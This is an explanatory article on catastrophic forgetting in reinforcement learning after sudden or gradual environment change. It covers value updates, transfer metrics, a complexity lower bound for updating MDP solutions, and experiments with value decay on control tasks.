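# Catastrophic forgetting after sudden environment change in reinforcement learning

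## How a trained agent meets a changed environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Combined with neural networks, it has produced programs that beat people at board games and video games, and engineers have applied it to recommender systems, industrial heating and cooling, and plasma control in fusion research. Most of these agents learned in an environment that stayed the same. If the environment changes suddenly, for example because a road closes or a robot's joint breaks, an agent can immediately lose most of its performance.

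The obvious response to a changed environment is to keep training the agent under the new conditions, but this can cause further damage. A neural network stores everything it has learned in one set of adjustable numbers, its weights. New training changes those weights and can erase skills that the environment change didn't affect, along with the outdated ones. Catastrophic forgetting occurs when training on new data overwrites the weights that supported an earlier skill and the agent loses most of that skill. This loss is separate from the initial drop in performance, which the environment change causes before any further training. The overall severity depends on how much of the agent's old competence was still valid, whether it survived, and whether recovery took less training than starting from scratch.

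### States, actions and values

Balloch's doctoral dissertation, *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2024), uses the drive from home to work to illustrate the problem. The same example can help explain the basic terms.

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states (here, the places along the way), actions (the roads the driver can take from each place), transition probabilities and rewards. The transition probabilities, or dynamics, give the chance of each possible next state for a given state and action. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action; for a commuter in a hurry, it could be minus the minutes spent. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

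A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state. A value function gives the expected future reward, either from a state, V(s), or from a state and an action together, Q(s, a). An agent with accurate Q-values also has a good policy, which is to pick the action with the highest value in each state. Many tasks add a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 to make distant rewards count for less, though γ can be 1 for a short drive.

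Suppose the road from home to a junction takes 10 minutes. From the junction the bridge takes 20 minutes and the ring road 28. After some weeks the commuter's values are right: −20 for the bridge, −28 for the ring road, −30 for setting out from home. An agent can arrive at such numbers by Q-learning, a common method that Graham (2023), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, sets out in this form:

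Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state the agent has reached, and "max" is the highest estimated value among the actions available there. The term in brackets is the error, the difference between the old estimate and the one implied by the latest step. The agent corrects a fraction α of this error, where α is the learning rate, and assumes that its estimate for s′ is accurate.

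Now roadworks begin and the bridge takes 45 minutes. With α = 0.2, the first slow morning lowers the bridge's value from −20 to −25, which is still better than the ring road's. The second lowers it to −29, and on the third day the commuter takes the ring road. After two mornings, the estimate at home is only −31, although the best drive now takes 38 minutes, because each visit passes a change in value back only one step. In time, one altered road can change the value of every place on the way to it. Much of the old knowledge is still correct, including the first ten minutes and the length of the ring road.

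When the roadworks end, the bridge is fast again, but its estimated value stays at −29, just below the ring road's −28. A commuter who always picks the route with the best estimate will therefore never discover the change. To avoid this, agents also explore, most simply by taking a random action with some small probability.

### Where the experience comes from

An on-policy method learns from the actions of its current policy, so it needs fresh experience whenever that policy changes. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Balloch uses as the base for most experiments, is on-policy. Off-policy methods such as Q-learning can also learn from steps taken by a different policy, including the agent's own earlier one. They can therefore store past experience in a replay buffer and sample training data from it at random. The buffer lets the agent use each step many times, and random sampling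 breaks up the correlation between consecutive steps that otherwise makes neural network training unstable.

Agents also differ in whether they learn how the world works. A model-free agent learns a policy or a value function directly. A model-based agent also learns a world model, which predicts the next state and reward, and can train on sequences that this model generates. Agents in the Dreamer family train their policies entirely this way. A model-based agent is like a commuter with a map, who can cross out a closed bridge and plan a new route, while a model-free commuter has to learn one over many slow mornings. A learned world model may be harder to correct than a map, however, because it is usually a neural network too.

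All these methods normally assume a fixed environment. Their update rule makes each estimate a running average over many visits, which settles only if the quantity being estimated stays the same. Engineers also usually freeze a network once they put it to use, which makes adapting to change harder. Balloch recalls that researchers found a strategy that beat KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, in 14 out of 15 games. KataGo did not adapt because it was not designed to learn from games played after training.

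*Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) points out that any task whose dynamics or rewards vary over time can be treated as a fixed task with time as a hidden variable. This preserves the fixed-environment assumption in theory. For a commuter whose route crosses a bridge that sometimes closes, the hidden variable would be whether the bridge is open. A commuter who could see the bridge from home would need two policies, one for each case, and the two would not conflict. But an agent usually cannot see the hidden variable and has to discover it by acting, as the commuter does by driving into the queue.

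### How fast, and what

Khetarpal and colleagues give exact definitions for the two timings that researchers study most. Let f(i, t) stand for the dynamics or the reward at time t, with i as the input. The change is gradual if some constant C exists such that

|f(i, t) − f(i, t′)| < C |t − t′|

for all inputs and times, so that little time allows only little change. It is piecewise if f equals one fixed function up to some moment, another up to the next, and so on. An abrupt change is a single such switch, usually unannounced.

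*Tracking Drift* (2026) varies the body mass and joint friction of two simulated walkers in three ways. Abrupt changes multiply mass by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3 and friction by one between 0.5 and 1.5. Gradual changes move the same factors from one bound to the other over time, and periodic changes vary them between the bounds as a sine wave. The range of conditions is the same in all three, but the timing affects how well the agent's existing policy still works. Under gradual drift the policy stays nearly right, so small corrections are enough and the agent collects useful experience while making them. After an abrupt change the policy may fail at once, and the agent then has to learn from the experience it collects while failing.

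Earlier conditions can return gradually or suddenly. Khetarpal and colleagues describe a taxi-driving agent that meets the morning rush, a quiet midday and the evening rush every day. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) contrasts the abrupt task switches of most earlier work with a hidden variable that drifts and may come back to earlier values. Whether conditions return matters more for forgetting than how quickly they change. An agent no longer needs to know how to cross the bridge if it is gone for good, but if the bridge closes every winter, an agent that forgets has to relearn the crossing every spring.

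The best response depends on the kind of change. The 2026 survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* covers agents that adapt by reading a record of their recent experience, without changing their weights. It classifies changes by the component that changes, the timing, and the evidence the agent gets of the change. According to the survey, keeping the full record may be adequate when the reward drifts slowly but harmful after a sudden remapping of the actions.

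As to what changes, three cases cover most of the field.

The dynamics may change, for example when a robot's leg breaks, or when the bridge slows down in a model that treats travel time as part of the dynamics. Knowledge that does not depend on the changed part remains valid.

The reward can change while the environment's dynamics stay the same. *DARLING* (2026) includes a clear example, a chain of five rooms with 84 positions in total. The layout is fixed, but the larger reward jumps between a place near the start and one in the last room. After each jump, what an agent has learned about getting around is still correct, but its values and policy are out of date. A world model would still predict movement correctly but get the reward wrong.

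The agent may also meet different states while the environment's rules stay the same, as when a commuter moves house and drives on other streets. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) calls this virtual drift, as opposed to real drift, where the right action itself changes. In its example, a robot earns 10 points for touching a certain object. Adding a new object that the robot should leave alone is virtual drift, because touching the first object is still right, whereas punishing the robot for touching the first object is real drift. Bagus and Gepperth (2022) tested virtual drift in *A Study of Continual Learning Methods for Q-Learning*. A simulated robot followed a line on the floor for 50,000 steps on a straight track, then for as long on a track with left curves, then on one with curves both ways. What it learned on the straight track stayed correct throughout, so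 any loss of that skill would be forgetting. Such cases are therefore the most informative tests of methods meant to prevent forgetting.

### Why a network forgets

For a small task, the agent can keep its values in a table with one entry for each state and action. Bagus and Gepperth explain that an update to the table changes only one entry, while an update to a neural network changes all the trainable weights. If new experience pulls the weights in the opposite direction from old experience, the old estimates become less accurate.

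A toy network with three weights illustrates this. The shared weight is −10, the bridge's own weight is −10 and the ring road's is −18. The network predicts the value of each road by adding the shared weight to the road's own, which correctly gives −20 for the bridge and −28 for the ring road. Then the roadworks start, and the agent trains on the bridge alone until the predicted value reaches −45. Both weights contribute equally to that prediction, so gradient descent, the usual training procedure, splits the correction of 25 between them, and each ends at −22.5. The bridge's prediction is now correct, but the ring road's has fallen from −28 to −40.5, though nothing has happened there and the agent has not driven on it.

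The network could represent both facts. With the shared weight still at −10 and the bridge's own weight at −35, it would predict −45 and −28, and training on a mixture of trips over both roads would find weights that fit both. The order of the data caused the failure. Zuffer, Burke and Harandi (2025), in *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same process in full-sized networks, where training readjusts weights that were optimal for earlier tasks to suit the current one and does the most damage when the new task needs very different internal representations.

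Storing values in a table does not fully prevent forgetting. If two tasks require different values for the same state and action, learning the second overwrites the value learned for the first. Graham tested tabular agents on mazes represented as graphs to see whether the similarity between two tasks is related to how much of the first the agent forgets. Over a hundred trials, the losses varied widely, and similarity on its own had no statistically significant effect. The results from this small setting therefore do not support the natural guess that similar tasks interfere less.

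Reinforcement learning is more exposed to forgetting than image classification, where someone else has collected the pictures, because an agent collects its own data by acting. If the example also includes a ferry that takes 35 minutes and whose estimate depends on other weights, an agent that wrongly estimates the ring road at −40.5 takes the ferry. It then gathers no experience of the ring road, so nothing corrects the mistake, and further training may make it worse. Bagus and Gepperth note that what an agent sees changes during learning even if the environment stays the same, because the agent explores less as it improves.

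The usual training objective makes the problem worse because it counts reward only until the end of the current episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. Khetarpal and colleagues show that this is a biased substitute for reward over the agent's whole life once episodes stop coming from a fixed distribution. In their taxi example, the agent would adapt to the morning rush at the expense of its performance in the evening. An agent could weight its updates accordingly if it knew what share of its future each traffic pattern would fill, but it generally doesn't know this.

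A replay buffer helps here because it mixes old experience with new and so imitates a fixed distribution. Bagus and Gepperth name two drawbacks: the memory it takes up and the delay before new experience has any real influence. The delay can be long. If a buffer of a million steps is full when the environment changes, 99 per cent of its contents still date from before the change ten thousand steps later. Some of that old experience is still useful, like the trips on the ring road, and some is now false, like the quick crossings of the bridge, but random sampling does not distinguish between them. A buffer that discards its oldest entries will eventually lose both.

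### Keeping the old and learning the new

If new training causes the forgetting, one remedy is to limit how much the weights change, but this also slows new learning. This conflict between retaining earlier skills (stability) and being able to acquire new ones (plasticity) is known as the stability–plasticity dilemma. Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021) observe in *Continual World*, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks for testing continual learners, that existing methods reduce forgetting by limiting plasticity, which hinders further learning.

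Storing a separate network for each task would remove the conflict, but Khetarpal and colleagues list three drawbacks: the agent must detect which task it faces, storage grows, and no task benefits from what the agent learned on another. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a third requirement, scalability, which is the ability to learn many tasks with limited memory and computation.

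It is also unclear whether an agent should keep everything it has learned. Khetarpal and colleagues mention a person who played tennis when young and later plays badly for lack of practice, which is hardly a defect of learning. After a real change in the environment, some forgetting is even necessary, since the agent has to discard the old value of the bridge. Balloch describes the aim as selective preservation, which means changing what the new situation has made wrong and keeping the rest. This is harder than protecting all the weights equally, which also preserves the network's errors.

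### Measuring what the agent lost and what it reused

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed testing a learner on every task after each stage of training and arranging the scores in a grid. The invented grid below shows scores out of 100 for an agent that trains on tasks A, B and C in that order.

| When tested | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
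| Before any training | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| After training on A | 90 | 30 | 5 |
| After training on B | 50 | 85 | 25 |
| After training on C | 40 | 70 | 80 |

Backward transfer is the change in performance on earlier tasks caused by later training. For each earlier task, it is the final score minus the score right after training on that task. Task A gives 40 − 90 = −50 and task B gives 70 − 85 = −15, so the average is −32.5. A negative value means forgetting. The final average over the three tasks, about 63, would not reveal this forgetting, because an agent that learned each task moderately well and forgot nothing could have the same average.

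Sign conventions differ between papers. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) reports a "negative backward transfer" that reverses the subtraction, so this agent would score +32.5 and lower would be better. Pan and colleagues define forgetting with a minimum of zero, so their measure never shows improvement on an old task. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) uses "backward transfer" only for improvements and "forgetting" for losses.

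Forward transfer, the help that earlier learning gives on a new task, causes more confusion because the term refers to two different quantities.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato define forward transfer as the network's score on a task before it trains on that task, minus the score of a randomly initialised network. In the grid, task B gives 30 − 10 = 20 and task C gives 25 − 5 = 20, for an average of 20. The 2026 paper that reverses the sign of backward transfer uses the same definition.

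Wołczyk and colleagues measure learning speed instead. They track the success rate throughout training on a task, take its average over the whole training budget (the area under the learning curve, AUC), and compare it with the average of a fresh network that trains on that task alone:

forward transfer = (AUC − AUC of fresh network) / (1 − AUC of fresh network)

The result is at most 1. It is 0 if the earlier training made no difference and below 0 if it got in the way, which is called negative transfer. Suppose that on task C a fresh network averages 0.60 and a network that has already learned A and B averages 0.50. Forward transfer is then −0.1 / 0.4 = −0.25. But the trained network started task C with 25 points, against 5 for the fresh one, and then learned more slowly. The two definitions would therefore give opposite results for the same agent, and Pan and colleagues warn against conflating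 them. A claim that a method "improves forward transfer" is ambiguous without the formula.

When tasks repeat in cycles, forward and backward transfer are hard to tell apart, because task A comes both before and after task B. *Don't Forget the Critic* (2026) therefore drops the distinction and computes one transfer score for each pair of tasks. It also acknowledges that a comparison at the end of training misses any forgetting that happened earlier.

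For a single sudden change, the more natural measure is how much experience the agent needs to adapt. Balloch counts the environment steps an agent needs after the change to reach 95 per cent of its maximum performance on the altered task, and separately measures the drop in performance before any adaptation. The step count covers only the runs that recovered, so a method that fails half the time and adapts quickly otherwise will look good. It should therefore be read together with the share of runs that succeed.

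The number of steps an agent needs to adapt is hard to interpret without a baseline. The natural baseline is an agent trained from random weights on the changed task alone, with the same training budget. If the old agent needs 800,000 steps to recover and a new one needs a million, the earlier training saved a fifth of the steps. If both need a million, it saved none, and if the old agent also lost skills that were still valid, fine-tuning (continuing from the trained weights) preserved nothing useful. The baseline depends somewhat on how well the experimenter tuned the learning algorithm, as Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge for their own measure.

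Step counts also don't show where the steps come from. Balloch observes that even to train a fresh network offline, someone must first collect data from the changed environment, and if the deployed agent collects it, the agent performs badly until the collection ends.

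## One changed transition and the cost of updating the solution

The smallest change to an MDP affects a single action in a single state, but its consequences can extend far beyond that state. An example with 13 states is small enough to count these consequences.

An agent starts at a junction where a short route leads to a goal in 4 steps and a long route leads to the same goal in 10. It can walk in both directions along either route. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and no other step gives a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, a state n steps from the goal has the value 0.9^(n−1), so the start has the value 0.9³ = 0.729. Between the start and the goal, there are three states on the short route and nine on the long one. Then a barrier closes the last step of the short route, and an agent that tries to take this step stays where it is.

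The start is now ten steps from the goal, and its value falls to 0.9⁹ = 0.387. The value of the state beside the barrier falls even more, from 1 to 0.9¹² = 0.282, because an agent there has to walk back three steps and then take the whole long route.

| State | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.729 | 0.387 |
| Short route, 1st state | 0.810 | 0.349 |
| Short route, 2nd state | 0.900 | 0.314 |
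| Short route, 3rd state (beside the barrier) | 1.000 | 0.282 |
| Long route, 1st state | 0.656 | 0.430 |
| Long route, 2nd state | 0.590 | 0.478 |
| Long route, 3rd state | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Long route, 4th to 9th state | 0.590 to 1.000 | the same |

Six states change both their value and their best action, including the first two states of the long route, where the quickest path used to go back through the start. The third state of the long route was seven steps from the goal in either direction, so it keeps its value and loses only one of two equally good actions. The other six states keep both their values and their best actions, so more than half of the agent's values were still valid after the change.

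### How slowly the correction spreads

Suppose the agent knows about the barrier and uses value iteration, a standard method that repeatedly sweeps through all the states, recalculating each value from the current values of its neighbours. The first sweep lowers only the value of the state beside the barrier, from 1 to 0.9. The start's value doesn't change until the fourth sweep. Values on the short route fall by only a tenth per sweep because each is recalculated from neighbouring values that are still too high. All 13 values are correct after 12 sweeps.

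An agent that started with every value at zero would need 13 sweeps. The first agent started with seven of its 13 values correct and needed one sweep fewer. It could have finished in six sweeps by resetting the six wrong values to zero and keeping the other seven, but it would have needed to know which six were wrong.

Q-learning is slower still, because the agent updates only the state it is in and moves each estimate only part of the way.

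A table leaves the seven correct values unchanged, but a neural network may damage them, as it did the commuter's estimate for the ring road. Suppose the state beside the barrier and the last state of the long route were both worth 1 before the change, and each gets half of that value from a shared weight and half from a weight of its own. Training the state beside the barrier down to 0.282 then also lowers the prediction for the last state of the long route, which the agent now depends on, from 1 to 0.641. If one-step updates carry this error back along the route, the value of the start state ends up at 0.248 instead of 0.387. The error lasts until the agent walks the long route to its end and collects the reward.

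### A lower bound for updating

In this example, updating the old solution took almost as much work as solving the task again. In *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, Papadimitriou and Peng (2023) proved that no algorithm can avoid this in the worst case if the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) holds. SETH is a conjecture about the difficulty of logical puzzles, and OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. The argument is still useful because it shows where the difficulty comes from, and it may be possible to base it on another conjecture.

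The setting is an MDP with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. In each round an adversary picks one action in one state and moves probability from one possible next state to another. Two probabilities have to change because the probabilities of all next states must add up to one. The barrier is a change of this kind, moving all the probability from the goal to staying put. After each round the algorithm must give the optimal value of the start state to within a certain tolerance. It does not have to write out the new policy. One change can alter the best action in almost every state, so requiring the full policy would make the result trivial.

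The theorem is that, unless SETH is false, no algorithm can do this in an average time per update much below S·A·H, the size of a table with one entry for each state, action and time step. (The formal bound is (S·A·H)^(1−o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as the problem grows.) With a million states, ten actions and 100 steps, the product is a billion operations for each altered pair. The bound applies even to an algorithm that only has to tell whether the start state's value ever reaches H/4 or always stays at or below H/100.

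Once the algorithm has read in the MDP, recalculating the whole solution to within a tolerance of ε takes about S·A·H·(H²/ε²) operations. If episodes are short and the tolerance is fixed, this is not far above the lower bound, so a cleverer update could save little computation.

### Why it is hard

The proof starts from the problem of deciding, given n sets of type B and n sets of type C drawn from a small universe of elements, whether any C is contained in any B. *Distributed PCP Theorems for Hardness of Approximation in P* (Abboud, Rubinstein and Williams, 2017) shows that, under SETH, no algorithm can solve this substantially faster than comparing all n² pairs. This holds even with a guarantee that, if no C is contained in any B, every overlap is only a tiny fraction of C.

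Papadimitriou and Peng turn the sets into an MDP. The agent first chooses one of the B sets, and the environment moves it to a random element of that set. If the element is in the current C, the agent then moves to a state that gives a reward, and otherwise to one that gives none. The value of choosing a set B is therefore the fraction of its elements that are in C, and the optimal value of the start state is the largest such fraction.

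Let B₁ = {1, 2, 3} and B₂ = {3, 4, 5}. If C = {2, 4}, choosing either set wins a third of the time, so the start state has value 1/3. If C = {4, 5}, the start state has value 2/3, because C lies inside B₂. Going from the first C to the second takes two changes, because element 2 stops winning and element 5 starts winning.

Because the universe is small, moving from one C to the next always takes few changes. The algorithm goes through every C after little more than n changes, and the values it computes along the way determine the answer to the set question. Answering that question requires about n² operations, so each change must take about n operations on average. The MDP stores a different B for almost every combination of state, action and time step, so n is roughly S·A·H.

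C may be much smaller than B, in which case even full containment gives a low value. The construction therefore stacks copies of the game, so that an agent that draws a worthless element can return and draw again in the next copy. If B is L times as large as C, L copies raise the chance of success under containment to 1 − (1 − 1/L)^L, which is at least 63 per cent. Without containment, the chance stays negligible.

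Updating the solution takes a lot of computation in this construction because each element belongs to many B sets. Changing one element changes the value of many choices at once, and the algorithm must examine a large share of them to determine which is now best.

### Adding an action is easier

Suppose the barrier has been closed long enough for the values to settle, and then someone opens it. In the same value iteration, the value of the state beside it rises to 1 in the first sweep, its neighbour's rises to 0.9 in the second, and so on. After six sweeps all the values are correct, and each of the six affected values has changed once, whereas closing the barrier took 42 changes to the same six values.

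Papadimitriou and Peng prove that this asymmetry is general. If the only changes are new actions, an algorithm can keep an approximate solution up to date in an average time of about H⁵/ε³ per added action, which depends on the number of states only through logarithmic factors. New actions can only raise the value of a state, and no value can rise above H. The algorithm passes a rise on to other states only when it exceeds ε/(4H), so it does this at most about 4H²/ε times for each state. When actions can also get worse, values can fall as well as rise, and this limit no longer holds. The advantage also disappears if the solution has to be nearly exact. Assuming SETH, they show that keeping the error to order 1/T over a sequence of T added actions takes almost T time per update.

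### Computation is not experience

The theorem covers only computation. The algorithm is told exactly what changed as soon as it changes, and recording the change in a table takes constant time. An agent in the world must also take steps in the environment to find out what changed, and the number of steps can be very different from the amount of computation. The agent that knew about the barrier made 12 sweeps over 13 states, or 156 recalculations, without taking a step. A Q-learning agent without a replay buffer would need a new step for every update in the same calculation.

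*A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (2025) gives an idea of how many samples it takes to learn from scratch. The method estimates every transition probability from observations and then plans as if the estimates were exact. For an MDP whose rules may differ from one time step to the next, the bound on the number of samples includes a term that grows as S·A·H³/ε². For a single new action, Papadimitriou and Peng's algorithm draws only about H³/ε² samples. An agent that knows where the change happened can therefore learn about it from relatively few samples, even if working out the consequences takes nearly as much computation as solving the task again. The same holds for an agent that only has to correct one rule in a world model made of explicit rules. An agent that doesn't know where the change happened may have to try many states and actions first.

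Papadimitriou and Peng conclude from their result that restarting may be better than updating. They suggest that a practical method could explore more after each change and start again from scratch once this brings diminishing returns. Some earlier algorithms already restart when enough change has accumulated, and *DARLING* adds a detector for the moment of change. But in the theorem, restarting means recalculating the values from a correct model, so the agent discards its old values but keeps its knowledge of the environment. A model-free agent that restarts loses both, and in the example it would have to rediscover the long route by walking it. The theorem therefore doesn't support restarting as a way to reduce the experience an agent needs.

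### What is left of the theorem

k-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions with at most k variables each. Trying every combination takes 2^n attempts, and SETH is the conjecture that no single percentage reduction in that exponent is possible for every k. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, report that the algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic need only 2^O(n log log n/√log n) time for every fixed k. This exponent grows more slowly than n, so SETH is false. A theorem that holds "unless SETH is false" therefore no longer rules anything out.

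The reduction shows that fast updates would solve k-SAT quickly, but fast k-SAT algorithms don't imply that fast updates exist. The new algorithms also don't help in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which covers every input that fits in a computer.

The theorem can probably rest on a weaker assumption than SETH, because its proof uses SETH only to show that the set problem is hard. Chen (2018), in *On The Hardness of Approximate and Exact (Bichromatic) Maximum Inner Product*, showed that approximating the largest overlap between two collections of sets is hard if the orthogonal vectors conjecture holds. This conjecture concerns two lists of n vectors of zeros and ones, each vector only a constant times log n long. It states that no algorithm substantially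 faster than n² can always tell whether some pair, with one vector from each list, has no 1 in the same position. SETH implies the conjecture, but the conjecture could be true even if SETH is false. Papadimitriou and Peng's construction needs a gap of only about a factor of 50 between containment and the alternative, and Chen's result covers any constant factor. The bound for changing MDPs should therefore follow from the orthogonal vectors conjecture, although neither paper draws this conclusion.

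That conjecture is still open. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, notes that the new algorithms are not known to refute it, and proves a version of it for circuits of constant depth, a restricted model of computation, with somewhat longer vectors. *Finding the Farthest in High Dimensions* (2026) still uses the conjecture to derive bounds on update time for a geometric problem. However, the conjecture is less secure than it looked in 2023. The conjectured difficulty of 3SUM, which asks whether three numbers from a list add up to zero, was refuted in the same month as SETH, and *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) refuted another conjecture that had supported the difficulty of orthogonal vectors.

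Other substitutes are too weak. Brunner and colleagues recommend an older hypothesis that the new algorithms do not contradict, but it excludes only running times such as 2^(n^0.99), and this proof needs to exclude 2^(0.99n). Some bounds for other problems with changing data need no conjecture. *Amortized Cell-Probe Lower Bounds for Dynamic Boolean Problems* (2026) reviews the classic ones, which grow with the logarithm of the problem size. For a table with a billion entries, that means about 30 operations rather than a billion.

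### When local repair is cheap

Even with a sound assumption, the theorem would describe only the average over a long sequence of changes that an adversary chose in an MDP built to be difficult. Many real changes are easier than this worst case.

An agent may not need to update its values after a small change. *Pausing Policy Learning in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2024) bounds how far optimal values can move when rewards and transition probabilities shift by a given amount. With a discount of 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, a total shift of 0.001 in the probabilities moves no value by more than 0.1. Under gradual drift, an agent can therefore leave its values alone for some time. The barrier shifts all the probability of the changed transition at once, which raises the bound to 200. That bound is uninformative here because no value exceeds 1.

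The layout of the environment can also keep the effects of a large change local. A state n steps away from the altered one can change in value by at most 0.9^n times as much as the altered state. The state beside the barrier lost 0.718, so states 26 or more steps away lose less than 0.05. On a grid where every place has four neighbours, at most 1,405 places lie within 26 steps, however large the map is. An agent that tolerates an error of 0.05 can recalculate the values of those places and leave the rest. This shortcut fails in Papadimitriou and Peng's construction because a large share of the states lie one step from each element.

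Their theorem also assumes a separate table entry for every state. They conjecture, but do not prove, that a similar bound holds for function approximation, in which a formula or a neural network estimates the values.

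## Gradual drift and sudden switches in simple control tasks

Unlike the algorithm in the theorem on update cost, most agents are not told what changed, and they have to judge how much of their old knowledge to give up. Two experiments from 2026 took opposite approaches. In one, a simulated car's engine slowly weakens, and the agent lets its old value estimates fade. In the other, the physics of a pole-balancing task switches without notice, and the agent stores policies that worked to reuse later.

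### A car with a weakening engine

In MountainCar, a standard test task, a car starts in a valley and has to reach the top of the hill on its right. The engine is too weak to drive straight up, so the car must rock back and forth to build up speed. The score drops by one point at every step until the car arrives. In *Space-Sampled Value Decay*, Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026) reduced the engine's force by tiny random amounts, so that it fell by a quarter over roughly 800,000 of a million training steps. Eventually, a swing that had once carried the car to the top no longer reached it.

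The agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), which combines Q-learning with a neural network and a replay buffer. Both the buffer and the network's weights can retain outdated information. As the engine weakened, the network's value estimates near the goal became far too high. True values in this task cannot exceed −1, yet even a DQN variant designed to reduce overestimation produced values of around 6,000. Outdated information was not the only cause, because a network with bounded internal activations kept its values within the possible range. Störck and colleagues suspect that the agent kept basing its estimates on its own estimates for longer than usual.

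### Letting old values fade

Their remedy comes from models of how rodents choose between options whose payoffs change. In these models, the animal updates the value of the option it takes, while the values of all other options move a little towards a baseline b:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a) + η b

The forgetting rate η is between 0 and 1. The rule would help the commuter who stopped using the bridge when its estimate fell to −29, just below the ring road's −28. With b = 0 and η = 0.015, the bridge's estimate rises above −28 after three mornings, and the commuter tries it again. If the roadworks are over, the drive takes 20 minutes and the commuter stays with the bridge. If not, the 45-minute drive lowers the estimate to about −31, and the commuter tries again eight mornings later.

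Space-sampled Value Decay applies this rule to whole tasks. At each training step, it draws random states from the entire state space and moves the values of their actions towards b. Ordinary Q-learning updates largely offset this decay in states the agent keeps visiting, but action values in states it no longer visits end up at b.

Whether this helps depends on which is further from the truth, the old estimate or the baseline. Suppose the last ordinary update of a value was τ steps ago and left an error ε, and the true optimal value moves by at most Δ per step. If the decay acts at every step, the old estimate keeps the weight w = (1 − η)^τ, and

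error now ≤ w (|ε| + Δτ) + (1 − w) |Q* − b|

where Q* is the present optimal value. The first term is the stale error, which grows with time, and the second is the baseline error. Take ε = 1, Δ = 0.01, Q* = −30 and b = 0. After 1,000 steps the stale error is at most 11 and the baseline error is 30, so the agent should keep its old estimate. After 2,900 steps the two are equal, and from then on it should adopt the baseline. The bound is therefore smallest with either no forgetting or complete forgetting. An agent doesn't know which case it is in, so Störck and colleagues choose a small η as a compromise. The bound is also made for drift. After an abrupt change, Δ has to be as large as the whole jump, and the bound says almost nothing.

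For a neural network, the method adds a second training objective that pulls the predictions for the sampled states towards their decayed values. In MountainCar, seven sampled states accompany each batch of 128 remembered steps. The method needs no extra steps in the environment, but the programmer must be able to generate valid states, which is easy when states consist of a position and a speed but hard when they are camera images.

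Setting b = 0 also encourages exploration in MountainCar. Because every true value is negative, states just outside the car's usual path look attractive, and the agent tries them when its old swing fails. Its sampled trajectories grew longer as the engine weakened, but nearly all still reached the top.

### Six tasks, and where PPO won

Störck and colleagues ran the method ten times on each of six tasks. In three tasks, one feature of the environment drifts: the car's engine, the push that balances a pole on a cart, or the mass of the cart under another pole. The other three switch abruptly. Two of these are versions of a lunar lander task, one with discrete actions and one with continuous actions. The lander has two pads, and the correct one changes about eight times in a million steps. In the third, ChooseBox, the agent must pick up the correct one of two boxes, and the correct box changes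 every 500,000 steps.

The base method was DQN, or soft actor-critic (SAC) for continuous actions, both off-policy. The comparisons included periodic resets, which reinitialise the network but keep the replay buffer, and regularisation, which pulls the weights back towards their initial values. PPO ran on a single copy of each environment. Another agent stopped training early and kept its policy. The table gives the average return over all of training, where higher is better.

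| Task | Base method | With value decay | Resets | Regularisation | PPO | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart, weakening push | 98.9 | 394.3 | 213.8 | 108.3 | **475.5** | 48.7 |
| Car, weakening engine | −187.3 | −177.3 | −187.3 | −171.9 | **−147.8** | −200.0 |
| Pole, changing cart mass | 945.0 | **984.1** | 911.0 | 901.1 | 860.1 | 390.2 |
| Lander, discrete actions | −280.6 | 14.3 | 1.8 | 6.2 | **24.1** | −110.9 |
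| Lander, continuous actions | −25.7 | −0.3 | −4.1 | **1.5** | −0.2 | −37.0 |
| ChooseBox | 0.7 | **1.6** | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.6 |

Value decay beat its base method and the resets on all six tasks. PPO performed best on three, including the car task that motivated value decay. PPO is on-policy, so it does not train on outdated steps. However, it failed to learn ChooseBox, and its return on the pole task with the changing cart mass fell sharply late in training. Value decay had the best average rank, 2.0 against PPO's 2.3, but the difference is not statistically significant.

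On the discrete lander, the DQN agent that kept training did much worse than the one that had stopped. The score of 1.6 in ChooseBox is modest, since a quick correct choice earns nearly 10. Value decay improved results on most of the tasks even when Störck and colleagues kept the environment fixed, so part of its advantage is unrelated to environment change.

They did not test whether the agents could still handle earlier conditions. Their problem definition assumes a single system that wears out and never returns to an earlier condition. That fits the engine, but in the other tasks a box or landing pad that was correct earlier can become correct again.

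### Regret against a changing optimum

To compare ways of reacting to change, researchers often use regret, the reward an agent misses by not acting optimally. In a changing environment, the benchmark has to change too. Dynamic regret compares the agent, at each moment, with the best policy for that moment:

regret = Σ [V*ₜ(sₜ) − Vₜ(sₜ)]

The sum runs over episodes t, sₜ is the starting state, V*ₜ is the optimal value under that episode's rules, and Vₜ is the value of the policy the agent used.

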